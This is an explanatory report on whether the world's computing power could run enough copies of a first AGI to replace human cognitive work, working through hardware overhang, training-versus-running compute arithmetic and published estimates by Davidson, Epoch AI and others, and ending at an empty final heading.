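# Would there be enough computing power to replace human cognitive work soon after the first AGI?

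## What does the question ask?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost every cognitive task as well as a human professional. One running copy would meet that definition, but doing everyone's cognitive work would take far more, because several billion people do that work at the same time. When the first AGI is trained, the world's computers might be able to run only enough copies to replace the workers of a small country. Or data centres might already have enough chips for AI to do all human cognitive work many times over, almost from the first day.

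*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a study of the speed of AI progress for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes between AI being able to perform a task and being able to automate it. AI can perform a task if it is capable enough, but automating the task also requires enough copies to replace everyone who now does it. In the full-length version, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagines an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks but automate almost none of them, because the world has only enough computing power to run one copy.

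Here, AI can replace everyone at a task once it can produce more equally useful work than they do. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful emails a day. Replacing people at one task can also increase the amount of AI needed to replace them at another. If AI takes over email and people spend the freed hours writing code, it will take more AI to replace human coding than before.

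All of this concerns what AI could do. Davidson counts a task as automatable only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that switching to AI would be profitable and that organisations could finish the engineering and workflow changes within a year if they made it a priority. Full automation, in this sense, means that AI is capable enough, and there are enough chips, for AI to do all human cognitive work. This could happen before anyone has lost a job, since organisations may not make the switch a priority.

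### FLOP, FLOP/s and chips

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. An amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, it performs about 9e19 FLOP in a day. "Compute" is the usual word for either computing power or the amount of computation it delivers over a period.

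Training produces a model by running a vast amount of data through a system and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good. The computation this takes is measured as a total, in FLOP. Davidson estimated that the largest training run as of mid-2022, which he took to be that of Google's language model PaLM, used about 3e24 FLOP. One H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 95 years to do that much computation, and ten thousand would need three and a half days. Real runs take longer because chips fall short of their rated speed. The training requirement is the FLOP needed to train an AGI once.

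Running a trained model, called inference, continues for as long as someone wants work from it, so it is natural to measure it as a rate. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The blog post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) gives the example of an H100 chip, which can produce about 2,000 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion parameters. If one copy needs 40 tokens a second to work at a useful pace, the chip can run 50 copies at once, each using 2e13 FLOP/s of its capacity.

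That model, Meta's Llama 3, is not an AGI, and nobody knows how much computing power one copy of an AGI would need. Another way to estimate this is from the human brain. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses 1e15 FLOP/s as a standard median estimate for the brain, with the caveat that the concept may not mean much. The older A100 chip delivered about 1e14 FLOP/s and rented for about a dollar an hour, so ten of them would match the brain estimate for about $10 an hour. By this estimate, an H100 could run one copy of an AGI, compared with fifty by the language-model estimate. Estimates of the number of AI workers could therefore differ by a factor of fifty.

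Davidson used the $10 to argue that once AI can do a task at all, it will probably do it more cheaply than a person. But a price of $10 an hour for the first few thousand copies doesn't mean that anyone could buy three billion of them. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the supply of chips would then limit how many AIs can run. He also acknowledges that the first AI able to do some valuable task may be very expensive to run.

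The supply of computing power is the compute stock, meaning all the AI chips installed at a given time. Because these chips differ in speed, this report counts them in H100-equivalents of 1e15 FLOP/s each.

### From chips to workers

The number of AI workers follows from a division:

AI workers = compute available for running ÷ running requirement

The running requirement is the FLOP/s needed for one human-equivalent worker, meaning the amount of running AI that does as much work in a given time as one human employee. A second division compares the result with the people whose work is at stake:

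worker ratio = AI workers ÷ human workers

At a ratio of 1, AI could just do all the work. "Many times over" means a ratio well above 1.

Copies and workers are different units because a copy can work more hours. An employee works perhaps 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a copy that matches the employee's pace and never stops does the work of 4.2 employees. Davidson lists similar advantages: an AI workforce has no one in school or retirement, it can use smaller models for easier tasks, and it may think faster than people do.

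A hypothetical fleet of one million H100-equivalents, used only to run AI, could support one million copies at 1e15 FLOP/s per copy, equivalent to 4.2 million workers. At 2e13 FLOP/s per copy, it could support 50 million copies, equivalent to 210 million workers. The ratio to a human workforce of 3.5 billion is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Owners of real fleets also use them to train the next model and run experiments. Spending half of a fleet's time on those would halve the number of workers it supports.

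Readers of devrandom's post argued about whether a million AI workers would be worth a million people. Cole Wyeth thought that human groups gain a good deal from their diversity, which a million copies of one model would lack. Another commenter worried that the copies would share the same blind spots. Devrandom answered that any improvement to one copy can go out to all of them at once, which is far quicker than people teaching each other. Neither side had measurements. The identity can account for either effect because it defines a worker by work done. The running requirement goes up if copies duplicate one another's mistakes, since it then takes more of them to equal one employee, and goes down if they pool what they learn.

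Davidson similarly prefers to measure the combined cognitive output of people and AI by the number of remote human workers who would add the same value. He chose remote workers because AI without a robot body can't do physical labour.

### Which human workers?

The denominator of the ratio needs to be defined as carefully as the numerator. Davidson defines a "cognitive task" as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. This covers nearly all office work and a large part of manual work. For example, a plumber is doing cognitive tasks when he looks at the leak, listens to the pipe, chooses a plan and decides from second to second what his hands should do next. The definition excludes only the purely physical part of the job.

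On this definition every employed person does some cognitive work, so the base is the whole employed population, about 3.5 billion people. This base is generous, because AI that could do a bricklayer's thinking would be of limited use without a robot or a person to follow its instructions. The usual round figure for office-type knowledge workers alone is one billion, but it is uncertain because it depends on which occupations are included.

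The number of AGIs can also be compared with a smaller group of people, such as AI researchers. One commenter objected to devrandom that a few million AGIs would join a world that already has 8 billion human intelligences. The reply was that those 8 billion are busy keeping a civilisation going, while the AGIs could concentrate on AI research. Both points hold, because the first compares AGIs with all humans and the second only with those who do AI research. Davidson puts the number of people working on the software of the most advanced AI in the tens of thousands, and a group of AGIs that would be negligible in the world economy could outnumber them many times.

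| Human workers to replace | Number | AI workers for a ratio of 10 | Copies running all week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone employed | 3.5 billion | 35 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Office-type knowledge workers | 1 billion | 10 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Researchers on leading AI software (taking 50,000) | 50,000 | 500,000 | 120,000 |

The ratio of 10 in the table is arbitrary, but it is close to the ratio implied by Davidson's threshold. He treats the year in which 10 billion AGIs could run as the point where AI's collective cognitive abilities significantly exceed humanity's. Ten billion copies running all week do the work of 42 billion employees, 12 times the employed population.

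### The hardware overhang

The worry that AI workers might appear all at once is older than today's language models. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument that several well-known AI researchers had made in one version or another. It ran: computers will match the brain's processing power within a few decades; once such computers are cheap, somebody will soon write the software for human-level AI; so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. ("Singularity" is the name for a runaway growth of machine intelligence that might follow.)

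The doubtful step is from cheap hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the talk, Sandberg (2010) noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He took this as a sign that the real shortage might be of insights, which don't arrive faster just because more people look for them. He thought ten thousand researchers working for one year would probably not achieve more than one thousand working for ten years.

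If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. Little computing power will be left for more copies, so the AI workforce can grow only as fast as the hardware does. If software is the bottleneck, chips will keep improving for years while researchers are stuck. When they find the missing insight, the world will have far more hardware than one AI needs, and many copies can start immediately. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". His title reflects the conclusion that AI should arrive gradually if it comes early and suddenly if it comes late.

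Later writers tend to borrow their definition of an overhang from the forecasting group AI Impacts. Its *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. In the opposite case, the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare. Usage has since changed. The post *Taboo compute overhang* warns that many people will misunderstand the phrase "compute overhang" unless the speaker defines it. Its own best candidate for a definition is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which is different from what AI Impacts described.

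In the hardware-limited case, the 2010 argument assumes that a project able to afford the first AI can afford to run only about one of them. This makes sense if running the AI takes more computing power than training it, but with present methods training takes more, and once it ends, the same chips are free for other work. An overhang can then exist even if hardware was the constraint all along, because the effort to build the first AGI also assembles the machines. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page from the website of a book on AI risk, includes this newer version of the idea, and devrandom's post relies on it too.

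### Two waits

The definitions above treat an overhang as something that either exists or doesn't, but in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long the transition would take. He observed that economic growth models tend to predict a large rise in output and in its growth rate when production and research are fully automated. The rise would be sudden only if two waits described in the report were short. They can be called the automation wait and the capital wait. The automation wait lasts from when AI can automate few tasks until it can automate nearly all of them. The capital wait lasts from then until the world has amassed enough computer capital for output per task to be much higher than it was when people did the work.

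The automation wait ends when AI can do every cognitive task and the worker ratio has reached 1, because Davidson counts a task as automated only once there are enough AI copies to do it. At that point AI can produce about as much research, medical advice and accounting as people did before. The capital wait is the time the ratio then takes to rise to 10 or 100. During that time, the volume of research or advice could grow far beyond what a human workforce ever supplied. Davidson thinks the capital wait will probably be very short.

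Economists have studied a similar pair of processes without focusing on chips. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models human work as many small tasks of differing complexity, with technology able to automate increasingly complex ones. Wages in the model depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital. The model thus also separates knowing how to automate a task from owning enough machines to do it at scale, and either can advance faster than the other.

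The first AGI arrives somewhat before the automation wait is over. When it arrives, one copy can perform every task, but the ratio still has to reach 1 and then go well beyond it. If there is a large enough overhang, the chips for both steps are already installed, and the delay is the time it takes to load the model onto them. In Sandberg's hardware-limited case, factories would still have to make those chips, which could take years.

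## Why could the computers that trained an AGI run many copies of it?

Once training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run the model. How many copies they can run depends on how much computation training takes compared with running the model. For a language model, both amounts can be calculated from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D.

To produce one token, the model passes its input through its parameters once, a step known as a forward pass. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP. Training also needs a forward pass on every token, to see what the model predicts, followed by a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore puts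 training at about 6N FLOP per token, which makes 6ND for the whole run. Dividing one cost by the other gives the number of tokens the same computation could produce:

tokens from one training run's compute = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The number of parameters cancels out, so training a model of any size on ten trillion tokens takes as much computation as generating thirty trillion tokens with it. A reader of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* similarly commented that a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same data, would take ten times as much computation both to train and to run.

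The chips did all this work within the length of the training run, T, so they can produce 3D ÷ T tokens per second. If one copy needs r tokens per second to keep up with a person, then:

copies = 3D ÷ (T × r)

In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson set r at ten, treating each token as worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. (How many tokens a real worker's job takes is a harder question, covered later.) At that rate, one copy would process 86 million tokens in 100 days, a common length for a large training run. Training a model on 8.2 trillion tokens in that time means processing about 95,000 times as many. Each token takes three times as much computation in training as it does when the model is running, so the same chips can run about 280,000 copies.

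### Why a costlier AGI comes with more copies

The formula needs a value for D. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports an experiment with over 400 models of different sizes, which tested how best to spend a fixed amount of training compute. The best approach was to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is usually called the Chinchilla rule, after the model that the researchers built to test it.

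With D = 20N, training takes 120N² FLOP, so the other figures in the table can be calculated from the training compute. The table assumes a 100-day training run, ten tokens per second and chips running at their full rated speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Copies per H100-equivalent | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e25 (about GPT-4) | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 2,300 | 122 | 280,000 |
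| 1e27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 116,000 | 17 | 2 million |
| 1e29 | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 11.6 million | 1.7 | 20 million |

The number of copies of an AGI that its training cluster could run grows with the square root of training compute, so a very expensive training run would not make the AGI rare. A training run a hundred times larger produces a model with ten times as many parameters, so each copy needs ten times as much computing power. But the cluster is a hundred times larger, so it can run ten times as many copies.

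The best model size grows with the square root of training compute only if the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same as models grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives a reason to expect that it does. The usual formula for a model's prediction error is E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The fitted values of α and β are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the best ratio would be (B/A)^(1/α) at every size of run, which is 20 when α is 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A. Nobody has tested this at 1e29 FLOP. A run that large would need 580 trillion tokens, and it isn't clear where that much useful data would come from.

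Twenty million copies running nonstop would do the work of 84 million employees, or 2.4% of the world's 3.5 billion workers. One training cluster is therefore far too small to replace everyone, even in the last row. Whether the world would have enough computing power to do so depends on how many other chips there are.

### What moves the count up

Developers now use far more training data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1 to 2 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and about 1,900 for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3. If a model will serve many users, developers can save money overall by spending more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. For a given amount of training compute, ten times as many tokens per parameter means about three times (√10) as many copies. At the Llama ratio of 1,900, the numbers in the table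 would be nearly ten times as large. Such a model would be somewhat less capable than one that followed the rule with the same compute, so reaching AGI this way would take a larger training run, which would raise the number of copies further.

The largest models seem to have followed this trend. In an October 2025 study of how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token. This is less than the 410 billion in the first row, which describes a training run the size of GPT-4's.

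Many models are also sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters to produce each token. N in the formulas is the number of these active parameters. If one in ten is active, producing a token takes a tenth of the compute it would take in an ordinary model of the same total size. The compute used for training could still generate 3D tokens, but D is larger because the same compute can process more training data. The computers could therefore run more copies.

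Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it according to how well the attempts went, has a smaller effect. Generating each attempt takes 2N FLOP per token and learning from it takes another 6N, so training on D tokens takes 8ND FLOP, which could later produce 4D tokens instead of 3D. But models trained this way tend to reason at length before they answer, so each worker may need more tokens.

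Tasks with slow feedback could matter more. A model learning to run a research project may have to work for thousands of tokens before anyone can tell whether it did well. Each lesson then takes more computation, but running the finished model does not. If every lesson takes a hundred times as much computation, the same total amount of training computation can only produce a smaller model, and the cluster can run ten times as many copies of it.

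Algorithms can also improve after the AGI exists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the number of copies as AK/c, where K is the compute available for running AI, A is the quality of the algorithms and c is the compute one copy needs when A = 1. Doubling A therefore doubles the number of copies, just as doubling the number of chips would.

### What moves it down

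Davidson noted that OpenAI didn't have enough memory to store 300,000 separate copies of GPT-4. It didn't need to store them separately, because a group of chips can hold one set of parameters and apply it to many tasks at once. A "copy" here means one of many streams of work that share the same parameters.

Each stream does need some memory of its own for its context, the text it has read and written so far, which can grow long during a long project. The estimate of 2N FLOP per token leaves out the computation needed to look back over the context, which is small when the context is short. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a fuller formula, in which this extra computation equals 2N once the number of tokens in the context reaches twelve times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). For a model with a width of 12,000, that happens at 144,000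 tokens, and each token then takes twice as much computation as the 2N estimate.

Memory speed is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the parameters and the context from memory. It can fetch the parameters once for many streams, but it must fetch each stream's context separately, so Epoch AI expects text generation with long contexts to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Users also want answers at a reasonable speed, which limits how many streams a chip can handle together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) therefore requires at least 35 tokens per second for each user in its estimate of how many tokens existing chips could produce.

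The table assumes that chips are used as efficiently for running models as for training them. Epoch's study of OpenAI assumed that chips reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed when running models. If they reach 40% in training, the number of copies falls by a factor of 1.3 to 8. Running models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones, would offset some of this reduction. Together, these losses are about as large as the gain from using more data per parameter, so the table is a fair first guess for a language model, to within a factor of ten or so.

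The answer would change much more if the AGI learned more like a person. Suppose it needed only 20 years of experience, and the developer fit them into a 100-day training run. The AGI would have to run at 73 times normal speed. If learning from an experience takes three times as much computation as having it, training would need 219 times the computing power of one copy running at normal speed, so the cluster could run only 219 copies. The large numbers in the table depend on training methods that use tens of thousands of years of experience.

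Devrandom acknowledges that a new approach with smaller training clusters would reduce the overhang, but argues that present methods may not use so much more data than people do. Devrandom estimates that a child takes in about 6e15 bits over 20 years, mostly through the eyes, while the training data for Llama 3 came to about 2e14 bits. This is a reason to think that an AGI will need a lot of data, but it doesn't show that the training computers could run many copies, because that number depends on how long one worker would take to get through the training material, and a child gets through 6e15 bits in only 20 years.

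### Published estimates

Several people have estimated how many AIs a developer could run, and most of their disagreement comes from the assumed cost of running one.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated that the computing power used to train an AGI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. He assumed that training would take 1e30 FLOP and running one copy 1e14 FLOP/s, based on a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses the brain and other biological comparisons to forecast AI. The training compute could then run one copy for 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could run 1.2 billion copies at once. The formula for language models gives only 63 million copies for a run of that size and length, because it implies that each copy needs about 18 times as much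 computing power.

Davidson's calculation for GPT-4 has the same structure as the table. He assumed that training took 3e25 FLOP over four months, which implies a cluster running at 3e18 FLOP/s, and used the Chinchilla rule to estimate that generating each token takes 1e12 FLOP. The cluster could therefore generate three million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 tasks at once. He then assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and data of GPT-4, and GPT-6 ten times those of GPT-5, which gives 3 million tasks for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

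GPT-5 turned out smaller than that. Ten times the parameters would have meant about 5 trillion, but Epoch estimates that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, at most a sixteenth as many. Davidson's later figures are best read as estimates for training runs 100 and 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, whatever the models are called. If developers keep models small, even the computers used for those runs would support more copies than he calculated.

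One H100 can run 50 copies of Llama 3 at 40 tokens per second each. Meta trained the model on roughly 24,000 H100s, so Devrandom calculates that the same cluster could run about 1.2 million copies. This count is high partly because the cluster was large for the model. Training took about 6e24 FLOP, which 24,000 H100s could finish in 6 to 12 days at between a quarter and half of their rated speed. A smaller cluster that needed 100 days for the same training could run only about 130,000 copies, with each running at the same speed.

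Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected about 100 million human-equivalents by 2027. His calculation, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, goes through prices:

- a company has tens of millions of A100-equivalent chips, each worth about $1 an hour;
- a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so the chips can produce about a trillion tokens an hour;
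- a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes about 200 million human-equivalents;
- half of the chips go to experiments, leaving 100 million.

Aschenbrenner was counting a company's whole fleet of chips, which he expected to be much larger than its training cluster. He also assumed that humans think at a sixth of the speed Davidson assumed. At Davidson's ten tokens per second, the estimate of 100 million would fall to 17 million. The calculation also assumes that an AGI will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. Aschenbrenner argued that better algorithms had so far offset the growth in model size, since GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had when it came out.

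Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, included this surplus in his definition of "powerful AI" in 2024 and repeated the definition in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used for training will be able to run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size expected by about 2027. He gives no calculation, but the formula gives between 1 and 10 million copies at ten tokens per second for any training run from 2.5e26 to 2.5e28 FLOP. If each copy also worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, millions of copies would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people.

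A 2024 essay, written for a course on AI safety, compares five methods of counting the first AGIs. For 2030, it assumes a 100-day training run of about 2e29 FLOP, a figure based on Epoch AI's projections. For the methods that count tokens, the table below uses about 13 tokens per second per worker.

| Method | Assumption about running cost | Copies in 2030 | Growth with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
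| Fixed ratio | Training compute is the same multiple of the cost per token as for GPT-3 | 7,800 | None |
| Flat cost | A token costs the same as from GPT-4 | 6.1 billion | Proportional |
| Human brain | 1e15 FLOP/s per copy | 22 million | Proportional |
| Chip speed | An H100 runs the model 100 times more slowly than GPT-4 | 20 million | Square root |
| Capability per token | A worker needs 10 to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person | Divides the other results by 10 to 10,000 | Same as the method it adjusts |

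The fixed ratio gives the same number of copies for a training run of any size, which the essay presents as a curious result. This happens because training compute divided by the compute needed to generate one token is 3D, or three times the number of training tokens, so fixing the ratio fixes the amount of data. GPT-3's ratio was about 900 billion, which corresponds to 300 billion training tokens. To use 2e29 FLOP on so little data, a developer would need a model with about 1e17 parameters, or one token for every 370,000 parameters. No developer would do this, and the essay ranks the method as the least appealing of the five.

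The flat-cost method errs in the other direction. It starts from an estimate that ChatGPT was producing 9 million tokens per second in 2024, equivalent to 675,000 workers, and multiplies this by the 9,000-fold growth in training compute. The result is as high as 6.1 billion workers because the method assumes that the AGI of 2030 takes no more compute to run than GPT-4, despite the increase in training. Aschenbrenner makes the same assumption, but for a much smaller change.

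The chip-speed method is more careful. It starts with an estimate that an H100 running GPT-4 can produce 256 tokens per second, which already accounts for slow memory. A training run 10,000 times larger should produce a model with 100 times the parameters, which would reduce the speed to 2.56 tokens per second per chip. Epoch projects that one company might have 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough to run 20 million workers at that speed. The formula gives 21 million for the same training run. The agreement is partly luck, because the essay's fleet is larger than the training cluster and runs less efficiently. Still, tens of millions seems the most reasonable estimate for a run of this size, unless the first AGI has to think at great length to match a person.

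### If training used up the money

All these estimates assume that the developer can keep using its chips after training. But a company that rents chips and spends 99% of its money on training could afford to run only 1% as many copies for the same length of time. For a training run of 1e27 FLOP, that would be 20,000 copies instead of 2 million.

A company that owns its chips has already paid most of their cost and needs money mainly for electricity and upkeep. Rented chips would also still be there after training, but somebody would have to pay for them. In the 1e27 row, one copy needs 5.8e13 FLOP/s, and an A100 has a rated speed of about 3e14 FLOP/s. At Aschenbrenner's assumed price of $1 an hour per chip, one copy costs about 20 cents an hour, or $2 if the chip reaches only a tenth of its rated speed. An AI that can do professional work and costs $2 an hour to run would earn far more than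 that. Its developer could start with a few thousand copies and use their earnings, or investors' money, to rent more chips.

Large developers also don't use all their computing power for training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them to run models for customers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites evidence that an even split between training and running models is close to the most efficient one, because using more computing power for either can reduce the amount needed for the other. A developer with an even split would have a second fleet of chips, as large as the one that trained the AGI, running older models. It could switch that fleet to the AGI when training ended, so the estimates for a single cluster are more likely to be too low than too high.

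### Paying for training once

Every human professional needs a long education of their own, but a developer pays to train a model only once and can spread the cost over all its copies. This is why a company can spend billions on training a single AI. In the table's examples, running all the copies for 100 days costs as much as the training did. If they run for two years, training adds only 14% to the cost of running them, or 7% with twice as many copies.

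Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and argues that it leads to increasing returns, where twice as much compute produces more than twice as much work. In its example, a developer spends 1e26 FLOP on training a model and another 1e26 on running it. Doubling the compute for running the model doubles the number of copies and the output. Doubling the training compute also doubles the output, because a better-trained model gets more done with each FLOP. If the developer does both, total compute doubles to 4e26 FLOP and output quadruples.

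The example rests on two assumptions about training compute, T, and the compute for running copies, I. The first is that output is proportional to I, since twice as many copies do twice as much work. The second is that the developer can cut T by a factor of x and keep the same output by raising I by a factor of x^c. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, so doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), which is four if c is 1. Epoch's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

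Developers can trade computing power between training a model and running it in several ways. Using more training data per parameter, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, takes more computing power in training and less in running. Letting a model reason step by step, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer, does the opposite. Epoch notes that such methods typically work over only a few orders of magnitude, and that beyond some point more training stops helping with a given task. The example also leaves out prices, which would probably fall if AI did four times as much of the same work.

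Within that range, the number of copies depends partly on the developer's choices. If c is 1, a company that has just built an AGI could use ten times as much compute to train a more efficient version and get ten times as much work from the same chips. A company racing its competitors might instead reach AGI sooner with a smaller training run, by letting each copy use far more computation. It would then start with fewer workers than the table shows, but could train a more efficient version afterwards.

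## How does the answer depend on how much computation AGI takes to train?

The cluster that trains the first AGI is probably too small to replace all human cognitive work, so the answer depends on how many other chips the world has by then. That number depends on how much computation training takes. If it takes an enormous amount, nobody can train AGI until the world has an enormous number of chips, most of which could then run AGIs. If it takes little, somebody might train AGI while chips are still scarce.

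Davidson quantified this with the Full Takeoff Model, the computer simulation behind his report for Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where anyone can change the assumptions and see the results. The simulation covers research spending, chip design, automation and economic growth, but the number of AGIs the world could run on the first day depends on three quantities: the computation needed to train AGI, the computation needed to run it, and the share of the world's computing that goes into the largest training run.

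### The three assumptions

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train an AI, so Davidson measures training runs in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020. If algorithms in 2025 are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a training run that uses 1e26 FLOP in 2025 counts as 1e27 effective FLOP.

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP, about 50 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. By this he means that 1e36 FLOP would have been enough if experts in 2020 had been given that much computing power and two to five years to learn how to use it. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he started from the median estimate in Cotra's report on biological comparisons, which was 1e35 FLOP for "transformative AI", meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times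 faster. He multiplied this by ten because he thinks AGI is harder.

He estimates that running each AGI would take 1e16 FLOP/s, also with 2020 algorithms. For simplicity, the calculations below count each AGI as one worker, although a copy running around the clock could do the work of about four.

The last assumption is about how much of the world's computing the largest training run uses. Davidson expects investment to rise steeply once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI could do for the economy. Within a few years of that, he expects the largest run to use about a tenth of the computing the world's chips can do in a year. Such a run would occupy a tenth of all chips if it lasted a year, or more than a third if it had to finish in 100 days.

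### Ten trillion AGIs

Training the AGI with 1e36 FLOP takes as much computation as running one copy of it at 1e16 FLOP/s for 1e20 seconds, or 3.2 trillion years. If that is a tenth of what the world's chips can do in a year, all the chips together could run 32 trillion copies at once.

Davidson gives a figure of about 10 trillion AGIs, "with some other assumptions". That is roughly how many a third of the world's computing could run. It would mean almost 3,000 AGIs for every employed person, so a factor of three hardly matters here.

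This is why he found that the compute needed to run AIs is "rarely a bottleneck" to automation. It isn't a bottleneck earlier in the transition either. His best guess is that AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks would take 1e32 FLOP of effective compute to train, 10,000 times less than AGI. If the largest training run by then used a tenth of the world's computing, there would be enough to run 3.2 billion AIs at 1e16 FLOP/s each. Replacing a fifth of the world's workers would take 700 million, and a less capable AI should also take less compute to run. In most of his simulations, requiring enough copies of the AI as well as enough capability changed the length of the transition by less than a year.

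A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that by the time the world had trained one AGI, it would be "not too far off" being able to run 1 billion of them, and that it would typically be able to run 10 billion within two years. One billion is 10,000 times less than 10 trillion. It would fit a training requirement far below 1e36, which suggests how much the answer depends on that requirement.

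### Where a shortage begins

If the largest training run always takes a tenth of the world's yearly compute, the number of workers is:

AI workers = 10 × training requirement ÷ (seconds in a year × running requirement)

If the running requirement stays at 1e16 FLOP/s and AGI takes 1e28 FLOP to train, the world could run about 320,000 AI workers. Replacing the world's 3.5 billion employed people would take 11,000 times as many. The world could run one billion AI workers if AGI took about 3e31 FLOP to train, and 3.5 billion if it took 1.1e32 FLOP.

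But an AGI that takes 100 million times less computation to train would probably take less to run as well. Under the Chinchilla rule, which Davidson also uses to compare AI with brains of different sizes, the computation needed to run a model scales with the square root of the computation needed to train it. Reducing the training requirement from 1e36 to 1e28 FLOP would then cut the running requirement by a factor of 10,000, to 1e12 FLOP/s. The world could run 3.2 billion workers instead of 320,000, and the shortage would almost disappear.

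That may be too optimistic, because at 1e12 FLOP/s a single H100 could run a thousand AGIs. The language-model formula follows the same rule but starts from a higher running requirement. For a training run of 1e28 FLOP, it gives about 1.8e14 FLOP/s at ten tokens per second, at which the world could run 17 million workers. The table compares all three ways of setting the running requirement.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Workers at a fixed 1e16 FLOP/s each | Workers if the cost falls from 1e16 as the square root | Workers by the language-model formula |
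|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 320,000 | 3.2 billion | 17 million |
| 1e30 | 32 million | 32 billion | 170 million |
| 1e32 | 3.2 billion | 320 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 1e34 | 320 billion | 3.2 trillion | 17 billion |
| 1e36 | 32 trillion | 32 trillion | 170 billion |
| **Training requirement for 1 billion workers** | 3e31 | 1e27 | 3e31 |
| **Training requirement for 3.5 billion workers** | 1.1e32 | 1.2e28 | 4e32 |

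If training AGI takes about 3e31 FLOP, the world could run a billion workers under either the fixed running requirement or the language-model formula. This is a coincidence, since the formula happens to give about the same requirement, 1e16 FLOP/s, for a training run of that size. The size of the shortage for smaller runs, or the surplus for larger ones, depends on which of the two is used. At 1e36 FLOP, even the lowest of the three estimates, 170 billion workers, is almost 50 times the employed population.

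Which column to believe depends on why AGI takes so much computation to train. If the reason is that the model has to be very large, each copy will also take a lot of computation to run, and the square root is a reasonable guide. But the reason could instead be that AGI has to learn tasks with slow feedback. That makes each lesson longer (its length is the "horizon length" in Cotra's framework) without increasing the computation needed to run the finished model. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds, so an AGI that needed month-long lessons could take 100,000 times as much computation to train as one of the same size that needed ten-second lessons.

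So if Davidson's estimate is too high because long lessons are unnecessary, the fixed column applies. Dividing 1e36 FLOP by 100,000 gives 1e31, and at that level the world could run 320 million AI workers, equal to 9% of the employed population. If the estimate is too high because a much smaller model would be enough, the shortage starts at a much lower training requirement.

### Davidson's warning

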